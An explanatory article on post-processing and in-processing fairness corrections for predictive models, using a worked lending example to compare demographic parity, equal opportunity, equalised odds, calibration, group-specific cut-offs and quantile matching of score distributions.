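# Post-processing and in-processing fairness corrections: accuracy, disparity and proxies

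## What does a fairness correction change, and what can it cost?

A fairness correction is a change to a predictive model, or to the way an organisation uses its output, that reduces differences between demographic groups in the decisions people receive. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Developers usually train them on past cases only to predict accurately, which doesn't ensure that approval or error rates are equal across groups. The two main kinds of correction are post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model, and in-processing, which adds a penalty or constraint on disparity to training. Both usually reduce accuracy, and the practical question is how much each reduces it for a given reduction in disparity.

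Much of the modern debate goes back to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores arrested people for their risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool made mistakes at roughly the same rate for black and white defendants, but the kinds of mistake differed. Black defendants who did not reoffend got a high-risk label at almost twice the rate of white ones, while white defendants more often got a low-risk label and then reoffended. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recount in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the tool's developers argued that a given label predicted reoffending about equally well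 for both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool, as a small example shows.

### From score to decision

A score is the number a model gives each person, read as the estimated probability of the outcome, here repaying a loan. To turn scores into decisions a lender also needs a cut-off: it approves everyone above the cut-off and rejects everyone below. If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the cut-off with the fewest expected mistakes is 0.5, since above that point an approval is more likely to be right than wrong. Unequal costs move it. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the general rule by comparing the expected value of the two actions. In the simplest lending case, where a repaid loan earns $g$, a default loses $l$ and a rejection does neither, lending to someone with score $s$ pays when

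$$s\,g > (1-s)\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

A lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should therefore lend only above 0.75.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. Its scores are calibrated, which means that in each group, 20% of applicants with a score of 0.2 repay, 40% of those with a score of 0.4 repay, and so on.

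| Score | Applicants in A | Of whom repay | Applicants in B | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The base rate, here the share of a group that would repay, is 60% in A and 40% in B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B. Of the people who would repay, 500 out of 600 in A get a loan, a true positive rate of 83.3%, compared with 200 out of 400 in B, or 50%. Of the people who would default, 200 out of 400 in A get a loan, a false positive rate of 50%, compared with 100 out of 600 in B, or 16.7%. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is 70% in both groups.

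This is the COMPAS pattern in miniature. The lender makes 300 mistakes in each group, but in A 200 of them are loans to people who default, and in B 200 of them are refusals of people who would have repaid. (The words need some care here. In the bail case a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant. In the loan case a false positive is a loan that goes bad, and the harm to a creditworthy applicant shows up as a missed true positive.)

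In this example, two applicants with the same score always get the same decision, whatever their group. The gaps come entirely from how scores are distributed within each group. Most of A's repayers score 0.6 or 0.8 because most of A does, while half of B's repayers score 0.2 or 0.4. The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off doesn't matter much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with 20,000 people, a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. Wherever the shared cut-off falls, members of the 50% group are wrongly approved more often and wrongly refused less often than members of the 30% group.

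Error rates average over everyone on one side of the cut-off, including people nowhere near it, so they depend on the whole distribution of scores. Economists call this infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates reflects the shape of those distributions more than the quality of the decisions. In the Broward County data, the rearrest rate for violent offences was 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. A model they fitted to the data ranked people about equally well within each group but still produced a much higher false positive rate for black defendants. They could remove that gap by making the scores for black defendants barely better than chance at separating high-risk from low-risk people, so equal error rates do not show that a model predicts well.

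*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, accepts that an optimal predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, but holds that error rates still show who bears the burden of the model's uncertainty. In the example, B's creditworthy applicants bear it, since the lender turns away half of them. Statistics alone won't settle whether that calls for a correction. The answer also depends on whether the recorded outcome is the right one, since an arrest, for example, is not the same as a crime.

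### Four definitions

A correction needs a fairness notion as its target. *Fairness in machine learning* (de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026) lists nineteen, sixteen of which compare groups. The debate over corrections mostly concerns four of these. In what follows, $D=1$ means an approval, $Y=1$ means repayment, $S$ is the score and $G$ is the group.

| Definition | Formula | The example at a cut-off of 0.5 |
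|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1\mid G=A)=P(D=1\mid G=B)$ | Fails: 70% against 30% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$ | Fails: 83.3% against 50% |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and also $P(D=1\mid Y=0,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=0,G=B)$ | Fails on both: the second pair is 50% against 16.7% |
| Calibration within groups | $P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s$ for every score $s$ and group $g$ | Holds |

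Demographic parity compares approval rates without considering who repays. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender with perfect foresight would approve the 60% of group A and the 40% of group B who will repay, missing demographic parity by 20 percentage points. They also point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They propose equalised odds and the weaker equal opportunity, which compare people with the same actual outcome, so a perfect predictor satisfies both. But both definitions rely on the recorded outcome as a measure of who deserved approval.

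Calibration within groups is a property of the scores, not the decisions. Without it, a score of 0.6 would mean one thing for A and another for B, and a lender would have good reason to read the two differently. But it is a weak guarantee. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, and the lender ignored everything except group membership, giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4. Those scores are calibrated within groups, yet a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of A and none of B. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scores applicants on their postcode alone can be calibrated and still shut out creditworthy people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) also prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a lender can't have both calibration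 within groups and balanced errors unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Few systems meet any of these equalities exactly, so researchers measure the distance from them. For demographic parity, the usual measure of disparity is the difference in approval rates, which is 40 points in the example. For equalised odds, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate. Both gaps happen to be 33.3 points in the example.

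### The frontier

To narrow the 40-point gap in approvals, the lender can approve more of B, reject more of A, or do both. Accuracy falls least if it switches the decisions for the applicants closest to the cut-off, who are B's applicants at 0.4 and A's at 0.6. Each switch replaces a decision that has a 60% chance of being right with one that has a 40% chance. This loses 0.2 correct decisions on average and narrows the gap by a tenth of a point. Closing the gap completely takes 400 switches and loses 80 correct decisions out of 2,000, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, or one point for every ten points of disparity removed.

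The straight line between those two end points is the example's frontier, the set of best available pairs of accuracy and disparity. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) formally places a pair of accuracy and absolute disparity on the frontier if no other achievable pair is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a broad class of fairness measures the frontier's location depends only on the population, what the decision-maker values and the chosen measure of disparity. The correction technique doesn't move the frontier, but it can greatly affect how close a given system gets to it. Their result covers one fairness measure at a time, so it excludes equalised odds, which has two conditions. It also takes the available information about each applicant as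 fixed. A lender that learned something new and relevant about its applicants would face a different frontier.

Because accuracy trades off against disparity along the frontier, an accuracy figure alone is little use for judging a correction. Suppose one method reaches 69% accuracy with a 30-point gap and another reaches 67% with a 10-point gap. Both lie on the frontier, and either could presumably have reached the other's position with a different setting. A third method with 67% accuracy and a 20-point gap matches the second on accuracy but is worse, because 68% was achievable at that gap. Comparing methods at the same disparity (or, equivalently, at the same accuracy) is the only way to tell a worse method from one that makes a different trade-off.

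Cruz and Hardt argue that many published comparisons were flawed because they compared methods at different levels of disparity. Researchers typically ran post-processing until error rates were equal, while the competing methods reduced disparity only partially and kept more accuracy for that reason. The methods also often started from different base models, which are the models trained for accuracy alone. If one base model is 72% accurate and the other 70%, the method that starts from the first may finish ahead without being any better at reducing disparity.

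### Which cost?

Accuracy is only one of several measures of utility, though we have so far used it to represent everything the lender cares about. A correction can preserve one measure while worsening another.

Ranking quality is the usual alternative to accuracy. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones, and 0.75 across all 2,000 applicants in the example. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0, so lower is better. Here it is 0.20. If the lender closes the approval gap by changing only its decisions, accuracy drops by four points, but the AUC and Brier score stay the same because the scores have not changed. If the lender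 instead halves every score and the cut-off, the decisions and the AUC stay the same, but the Brier score worsens to 0.275. That would matter to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities, for instance to set interest rates.

Disparity can also be measured in rankings. *FairPOT* (2025) draws its frontier between AUC and a gap in cross-group rankings. In the example, whatever the cut-off, a repayer from A outranks a defaulter from B 89% of the time, while a repayer from B outranks a defaulter from A only 50% of the time.

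The loss may look different again when measured in profit. The lender described earlier earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. At the accuracy-maximising cut-off of 0.5, it loses 200. At 0.75, it lends only to the 500 people with a score of 0.8 and earns 100, although accuracy falls to 65%. Approval rates are then 40% in A and 10% in the other group. The least expensive way to equalise them is to refuse 300 applicants in A who would each have earned the lender 0.2 on average, which removes 60% of its profit. With the same applicants and scores, demographic parity therefore lowers accuracy by four points if the lender was maximising accuracy, or profit by 60% if it was maximising profit.

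Hardt and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on 301,536 real American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. For a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, they compared the profit under each rule with the maximum, which comes from setting a separate profit-maximising cut-off for each group. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The ordering is more informative than the exact figures. Hardt and colleagues counted a serious delinquency on any of a person's accounts as default, partly because this more common outcome brings out the differences between the definitions. *Classification* also notes that the losses may be overstated, because only aggregate statistics were available and nobody could retrain the score with a fairness target in mind.

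### Where the corrections enter

A decision system has four parts: training data, training, scores and decisions. A fairness correction can be made at any of them. Pre-processing, a third option besides in-processing and post-processing, changes the data before training, for example by reweighting or relabelling past cases.

In-processing changes what the training procedure optimises. The most direct form adds a fairness regulariser, so that the model minimises prediction error plus a penalty of λ times the disparity, where λ is a chosen weight. Another form, which de Bodt and colleagues describe, trains a second model to guess group membership from the first model's predictions and rewards the first for making those guesses inaccurate. *Classification* says that in-processing can potentially achieve the highest utility because the model can adapt everything it learns to the fairness target,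 but controlled comparisons do not always find that it does. In-processing requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and each method typically works only for certain classes of model.

Post-processing adjusts a model's output after training. It works with any model because it needs only the scores, the group memberships and a sample of known outcomes to calibrate the adjustment. A bank that buys its credit scores from an outside agency may have no other choice. The common objection is that post-processing, in its standard form, openly sets a different threshold for each group.

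## How do separate cut-offs for each group equalise decisions?

A group's approval rate and error rates depend on the cut-off the lender uses for that group, so a lender can bring these rates together across groups by setting a different cut-off for each. *Classification* recounts that Robert Thorndike proposed separate cut-offs for test scores in 1971, so that each group's share of positive predictions would match its share of positive outcomes. Most later work builds on the version by Hardt and colleagues, which *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still uses as its benchmark.

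That version starts from what Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, a rule that decides from the score and group membership alone, possibly with a random draw. The lender can choose only the probability of approval for each combination of group and score, which in the running example means eight numbers. A plain cut-off sets each probability to 0 or 1.

### Equal approval rates

To reach demographic parity in the example, the lender can approve 50% of each group. It refuses 200 of A's 300 applicants who score 0.6 and approves 200 of B's 300 applicants who score 0.4. These are the 400 reversals already counted, and they close the approval gap but reduce accuracy to 66%. Under Thorndike's rule, the lender would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, matching the base rates. That takes 100 reversals in each group, halves the approval gap to 20 points and leaves accuracy at 68%.

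The lender has to choose by lottery which 100 people in A to approve and which 200 to refuse, because all 300 have the same score. Without a lottery, cut-offs give approval rates of 40%, 70%, 90% or 100% in A and 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% in B, so the lender can match the rates only by approving everyone or no one. Accuracy is 50% in both cases.

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that the most accurate rule with equal approval rates approves the same top-scoring share of each group, and needs a lottery at no more than one score per group. They also show that the lender can find the best share by checking only the shares at which one group's next score begins. This works because approving one more person with score $s$ changes the expected number of errors by $1-2s$, so total errors form a convex curve made of straight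 pieces. In the example, any common approval rate from 40% to 60% gives the highest accuracy, 66%. At 40%, approving everyone in A with a score of 0.8 fills that group's share exactly, so the lender needs a lottery only in B.

### Why the first reversals are cheap

In the example, every reversal loses the same number of correct decisions on average, because everyone next to the cut-off has a score of exactly 0.4 or 0.6. Real scores usually take many more values. Reversing a decision about someone with score $s$ loses $|2s-1|$ correct decisions on average, which is 0.02 at a score of 0.51 and 0.4 at a score of 0.7. A lender with continuous scores can therefore start with people whose scores are near 0.5, and move on to scores further from 0.5 only as it closes more of the gap.

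Suppose each group has ten applicants for every hundredth of a point on the score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the approval gap is again 40 points. Closing the gap requires moving A's cut-off up to 0.7 and B's down to 0.3. This reverses 200 decisions in each group and adds an average of 0.2 expected errors per reversed decision. The total is the same as before, but the errors now accumulate differently, with decisions near 0.5 adding almost none and those near 0.3 or 0.7 adding about 0.4 each.

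| Approval gap removed | Accuracy lost with the example's four scores | Accuracy lost with continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| 20 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 40 points | 4 points | 4 points |

Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing it. The exact ratio depends on the even spread of scores, but the general pattern holds more widely. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap for demographic parity, equal opportunity and other linear measures of disparity. Each further point of disparity removed therefore adds at least as much error as the one before. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains an earlier proof of convexity, which doesn't extend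 to the ratio of two groups' approval rates.

Zeng and colleagues also give the cut-offs explicitly. For demographic parity with continuous scores, the most accurate rule for a permitted gap approves people when

$$s > \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_A}\ \text{ in group A}, \qquad s > \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_B}\ \text{ in group B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of all applicants and $t$ is the smallest shift that brings the gap down to the permitted level. With groups of equal size the two cut-offs move equally far from 0.5. Otherwise the smaller group's cut-off moves further, because one reversal changes a small group's approval rate by more and so is worth a higher price.

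### Matching error rates

Equal opportunity and equalised odds compare true and false positive rates, so the natural picture is a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. Each cut-off gives one point per group. The points for all possible cut-offs trace the group's ROC curve, the curve behind the AUC. In the example the lender has these choices:

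| Approve everyone scoring at least | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two cut-offs' points on the curve by choosing at random between the cut-offs. If it applies a cut-off of 0.8 to half of A's applicants and 0.6 to the other half, A's rates are 35% and 68.3%. Together, these mixtures fill the convex hull of the curve, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. Hardt and colleagues show that a lender never needs more than two cut-offs per group to reach a point in the hull. The lender refuses people below both cut-offs, approves people above both, and approves those in between with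 a fixed probability.

Equal opportunity only requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, which means the same true positive rate. If the curves are continuous, each passes through every height, so the lender can choose a rate and read off one cut-off per group, without a lottery. The lender's cost is a convex function of the chosen rate, so a simple search finds the rate that minimises it.

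A lottery is necessary here too, because the example has only four scores and no true positive rate below 100% appears in both groups' columns. Refusing an applicant with a score of 0.6 in A lowers A's true positive rate by 0.6/600, or a tenth of a percentage point. Approving one with a score of 0.4 in B raises B's rate by 0.4/400, the same amount. Closing the 33.3-point gap therefore takes about 333 reversed decisions and lowers accuracy to 66.7%.

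Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false-positive and true-positive rates, so their shared point must lie in both hulls. The best available points are on the upper-left edge of the overlap, which follows whichever group's curve is lower. Where one curve is strictly above the other, the lender has to use a point below the better-predicted group's curve, which no single cut-off can produce. Suppose the lender can only reach a false-positive rate of 30% and a true-positive rate of 60% in the worse-predicted group. In the better-predicted group, a strict cut-off gives 5% and 45%, and a lax one gives 80% and 90%. Randomly applying the strict cut-off two-thirds of the time and the lax one otherwise gives exactly 30% and 60%. Anyone in that group who scores between the two cut-offs then has a one-in-three chance of a loan, whatever their exact score.

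Exact equalised odds makes decisions about one group worse than they need to be. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, any better-than-chance predictor can be corrected to satisfy equalised odds and still beat chance, but the corrected predictor performs no better than the original did on the group it predicted least well. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that randomised decisions can give two people with identical applications different answers. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) nevertheless holds that exact group fairness with useful accuracy generally requires some randomness. Its method adds random noise to the scores, which also breaks ties.

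In the running example, equalised odds loses no more accuracy than equal opportunity. The hulls of A and B share an edge from (20%, 53.3%) to (46.7%, 80%), and every point on it gives 66.7% accuracy. This is because A happens to have as many repayers as B has defaulters, so the reversals that close one gap also close the other.

### The linear programme

The best point can be found with a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the simplest case, a lender has only yes-or-no decisions to correct. For each group, it chooses the probability of granting a loan to people whose original decision was yes, and the probability for people whose original decision was no. The error rates are linear in these four probabilities.

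The best equalised-odds solution for the example's decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 refuses a random quarter of the people in A who had been approved and approves a random quarter of the people in B who had been refused. Accuracy falls to 62.5%. It was 66.7% when the lender used the scores, because it could reverse only the decisions it was least sure about.

Cruz and Hardt extend the programme to allow a chosen gap $r$. They trace the habit of running post-processing to exact equality back to software: the exact version has a simple search, while popular packages lacked an efficient relaxed one. Write $f_g$ and $t_g$ for the false and true positive rates in group $g$, $D_g$ for the group's hull, $n_{g0}$ and $n_{g1}$ for its numbers of defaulters and repayers, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ for the costs of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal. The lender then solves

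$$\min_{f,\,t}\ \sum_g \big[\,c_0\, n_{g0}\, f_g + c_1\, n_{g1}\,(1-t_g)\,\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (f_g,t_g)\in D_g,\qquad |f_g-f_h|\le r,\qquad |t_g-t_h|\le r \quad\text{for all groups } g,h.$$

A finite sample gives each curve a finite number of corners, so every hull is a polygon, and a point lies inside it if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. At $r=0$ all groups share one point, which is the 2016 method. A large enough $r$ removes the constraint. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the same geometry but chooses each group's rates within these regions instead of searching directly over thresholds.

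Allowing the groups' rates to differ slightly can make the lottery unnecessary. In the example, one exact solution approves only applicants at 0.8 in A, while in B it approves everyone at 0.6 or above and a random one in nine of those at 0.4. If the lender instead refuses everyone in B at 0.4, the groups' rates differ by 3.3 points on both measures. With $r$ set to 3.3 points, these two cut-offs are optimal, and accuracy rises slightly, to 67%.

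The same thing happens with continuous scores. The better-predicted group's point only has to fall within a square around the other group's point, rather than match it exactly. If the better-predicted group's ROC curve passes through that square, a plain cut-off may be enough. Cruz and Hardt show a case in which an allowance of five percentage points moves every group to the edge of its hull and removes the need for randomisation. The allowance needed depends on how far apart the curves are, so five points won't always be enough.

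### What each rule cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues compared profits using American credit scores for four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white. Their lender's break-even point is 82%, so a wrong approval costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a wrong refusal.

| Rule | How it sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group avoid default | 100% |
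| Single cut-off | One for everyone, where 82% of all borrowers avoid default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, with equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with random approval in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, with equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The single cut-off loses so little profit because a given score meant nearly the same default risk in every group. Unlike in the running example, equalised odds gives up almost three times as much profit as equal opportunity, because the groups' ROC curves differ. The scores predicted default best among white borrowers. The lender can still use that accuracy under equal opportunity, but under equalised odds it has to classify every group as poorly as it classifies the one that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, because the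 lender bears the cost and can reduce it by collecting better data on that group.

Under the profit-maximising and single cut-offs, black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others. Demographic parity, which equalises approval rates, reversed that pattern. *Classification* repeats the exercise for a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. In that case, equal approval rates give black borrowers a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian borrowers. The groups also differed greatly in size. Of the 174,047 people in the *Classification* table with both a score and an outcome, 133,165 were white and 18,274 were black. Total profit therefore depends mostly on how a rule affects white borrowers, and the percentages would change in a population with a different mix.

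### What the lender has to know

The lender fits the cut-offs using a sample of past cases. It needs only the number of repayers and defaulters at each score in each group, so Hardt and colleagues note that an organisation could do the fitting under formal privacy protection. They also prove that correcting near-optimal scores gives near-optimal fair decisions.

To apply the cut-offs, the lender needs only each new applicant's score and group. The same is true of socialfoundations' *error_parity package*, the software that Cruz and Hardt released. Its fitting step takes features, outcomes, group labels and, optionally, precomputed scores, and its prediction step takes features and group labels. The package uses the features only to compute the score. Nothing can replace the group label, so the lender must have one for every applicant when making the decision.

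## What does a monotone transformation of the score change, and what does it keep?

Separate cut-offs change decisions and leave the scores alone. A lender can instead transform the scores and keep one cut-off for everyone, which is useful if it passes the scores on or uses them to set interest rates. Most corrections of this sort are monotone transformations: they never reverse the order of two people who get the same transformation. What they achieve depends on whether everyone gets the same one or each group gets its own. (Separate cut-offs are the simplest group-specific case, since raising A's cut-off by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering A's scores by 0.1.)

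### One transformation for everyone

Suppose the lender replaces every score $s$ with $s' = 0.5 + 0.1(s-0.5)$. The four scores in the running example become 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.5 still approves 70% of A and 30% of B. But the gap between the groups' mean scores falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Anyone judging by mean scores would conclude that the lender had removed nine-tenths of the disparity, although it hasn't changed any decisions. The only real effect is to make the scores worse as probabilities, raising the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.24.

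A shared transformation changes decisions only if it moves people across the cut-off. If the lender halved every score and left the cut-off at 0.5, it would refuse all 2,000 applicants. The lender could always reach the same decisions by keeping the original scores and moving a shared cut-off instead.

Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2024) that an organisation could hide a disparity this way, by shrinking the parts of the scale where the groups differ most and stretching the parts where they differ least. Their proposed measure averages the gap in approval rates across all possible cut-offs, weighting each cut-off by the number of people with that score. In the example, approving everyone above 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 gives gaps of 30, 40, 30 and 0 points, so the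 average is 25. It is still 25 after the rescaling, because the measure depends only on the ranking.

The same averaging works for true and false positive rates, but the result depends on how the cut-offs are weighted. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000. When they spread the cut-offs evenly over the score range, the gap between men and women averaged 16.1 points in true positive rates and 11.8 points in false positive rates. When they weighted the cut-offs by the number of people, the gaps were 10.7 and 16.4 points, making the false positive gap the larger of the two.

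*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) had already proposed another rank-based measure, the xAUC disparity. It is the difference between the two cross-group ranking probabilities given earlier, 89% for A's repayers and 50% for B's, and no shared rescaling can change it. Becker and colleagues prove that if true and false positive rates match at every cut-off, measures based on ROC curves show no disparity, but that the reverse doesn't hold. For the COMPAS scores, the ROC curves of black and white defendants differed by 1.6 points on average, while the true positive rates at shared cut-offs differed by 16.

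A measure that responds to rescaling can be useful. In *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) use the Wasserstein distance because it responds to the same changes as squared error and similar measures of accuracy. It is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's, so dividing every score by ten also divides the distance by ten. If a lender sets interest rates directly from the score, compressing the scores brings the groups' rates closer together but matches rates to risk less well. For a lender that only ranks applicants or applies a cut-off, a rank-based measure is safer.

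### Matching the groups' distributions

A separate monotone transformation for each group keeps the order within groups but can change the order between them. No applicant loses out to a lower-scoring member of the same group, an outcome people might resent, but an applicant from B can move ahead of one from A who originally scored higher.

The standard method is quantile matching, which gives the same new score to people who hold the same rank within their own groups. Let $Q_g(u)$ be the score at rank $u$ in group $g$, so that $Q_g(0.5)$ is the group's median. The lender wants one common set of scores $Q(u)$ that stays as close as possible to the originals, which means minimising

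$$\sum_g p_g \int_0^1 \big(Q_g(u)-Q(u)\big)^2\,du,$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of applicants. The lender can solve this separately at each rank. The number with the smallest weighted squared distance from several others is their weighted mean, so

$$\bar Q(u) = p_A\,Q_A(u) + p_B\,Q_B(u).$$

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that this gives the lowest possible squared error when the distribution of scores has to be the same in every group. The common distribution is called a Wasserstein barycentre because it minimises the weighted average squared distance from the groups' own distributions. In the running example the groups are equally large, so each new score is a simple average.

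| Rank within the group, from the bottom | Score in A | Score in B | New score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10–30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30–40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40–60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 70–90% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 90–100% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The median applicant in A had a score of 0.6 and the median applicant in B had 0.4, and both move to 0.5. If A made up 80% of applicants, both would move to 0.56, so the smaller group's scores change more. Ties must again be broken at random, so of A's 300 applicants at 0.6, a random 100 get 0.4 and the other 200 get 0.5. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to every score.

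Approval rates are now equal across groups wherever the lender puts its cut-off. If it approves everyone above 0.5, it approves 40% of each group and is 66% accurate, the highest accuracy possible with equal approval rates (demographic parity). The profit-maximising lender with a cut-off of 0.75 approves 10% of each group and earns 40, the most it could earn under demographic parity.

Suppose the original scores are calibrated, and a lender that approves the same share of groups A and B is considering a slightly larger share. The next applicants in line have the same rank within their groups, and their average chance of repaying, weighted by group size, equals the matched score at that rank. Approving them is profitable if that average is above the lender's break-even point. The same matched scores therefore give the best equal-approval rule for every lender, whatever its costs.

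The matching lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.716 and worsens the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.214. Because demographic parity does not account for base rates, it also overcorrects the xAUC disparity. A repayer from A now outranks a defaulter from B 69% of the time, while a repayer from B outranks a defaulter from A 76% of the time.

To estimate the transformation, a lender needs past applicants' scores and groups but not their outcomes, which helps because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some disparity remains because the sample is finite. Chzhen and colleagues show that, for any base model, the largest gap in approval rates at any cut-off is on average at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of past applicants in the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people, this bound is about 6 percentage points.

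### Closing part of the gap

A lender that wants to remove only part of the disparity can mix the old and new scores. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, show that the best way to reduce disparity to a share $\alpha$ of its original level is to use

$$s_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\; s_{\text{old}} + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\; s_{\text{matched}},$$

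and that this adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2$ times as much squared error as full matching. Halving the disparity therefore costs only about 8.5% as much as removing it.

That figure makes the trade-off look better than it is, because Chzhen and Schreuder measure disparity as a squared distance. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the difference in mean scores falls only from 0.20 to 0.14. Halving the difference to 0.10 requires $\alpha = 1/4$ and causes 25% of the accuracy loss of full parity, the same ratio as for cut-offs with continuous scores. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) uses the same mixing rule to derive explicit formulas for linear models.

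Mixing can also reduce the difference in mean scores without changing any decisions. If the lender keeps 60% of the old score, the difference falls to 0.12. A's applicants who started at 0.6 now have at least 0.52, and B's who started at 0.4 have at most 0.48, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the approval gap is still 40 points. With continuous scores, some decisions would change straight away, but approval rates would not necessarily converge as fast as mean scores.

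Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, show that the best partial correction depends on how one measures the remaining gap. For two groups, let $\Delta(u)$ be the gap between their scores at rank $u$, and let stars mark the original values. The added squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_g p_g \int_0^1 (Q_g^*-Q_g)^2\,du = \int_0^1 (\bar Q^*-\bar Q)^2\,du + p_A p_B \int_0^1 (\Delta^*-\Delta)^2\,du.$$

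The first part concerns the groups' weighted average at each rank. Changing that average adds error and does nothing for fairness, so the best correction leaves it alone and only narrows the gap. In the example the gap is 0.4 at 20% of ranks, 0.2 at 60% and zero at the rest. There are three ways to halve its average:

| Rule | A gap of 0.2 becomes | A gap of 0.4 becomes | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
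| Subtract the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.0031 |
| Shrink every gap by the same proportion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0035 |
| Cap every gap at the same level | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0046 |

Subtraction reduces the average gap with the least loss of accuracy, but it leaves the widest gaps largely in place. Shrinking, which is equivalent to mixing old and new scores, is best for reducing the root-mean-square gap. Capping loses the most accuracy here, but it is the only one of the three that is guaranteed to limit the gap at every rank. Wang and colleagues prove that all three keep the order within each group.

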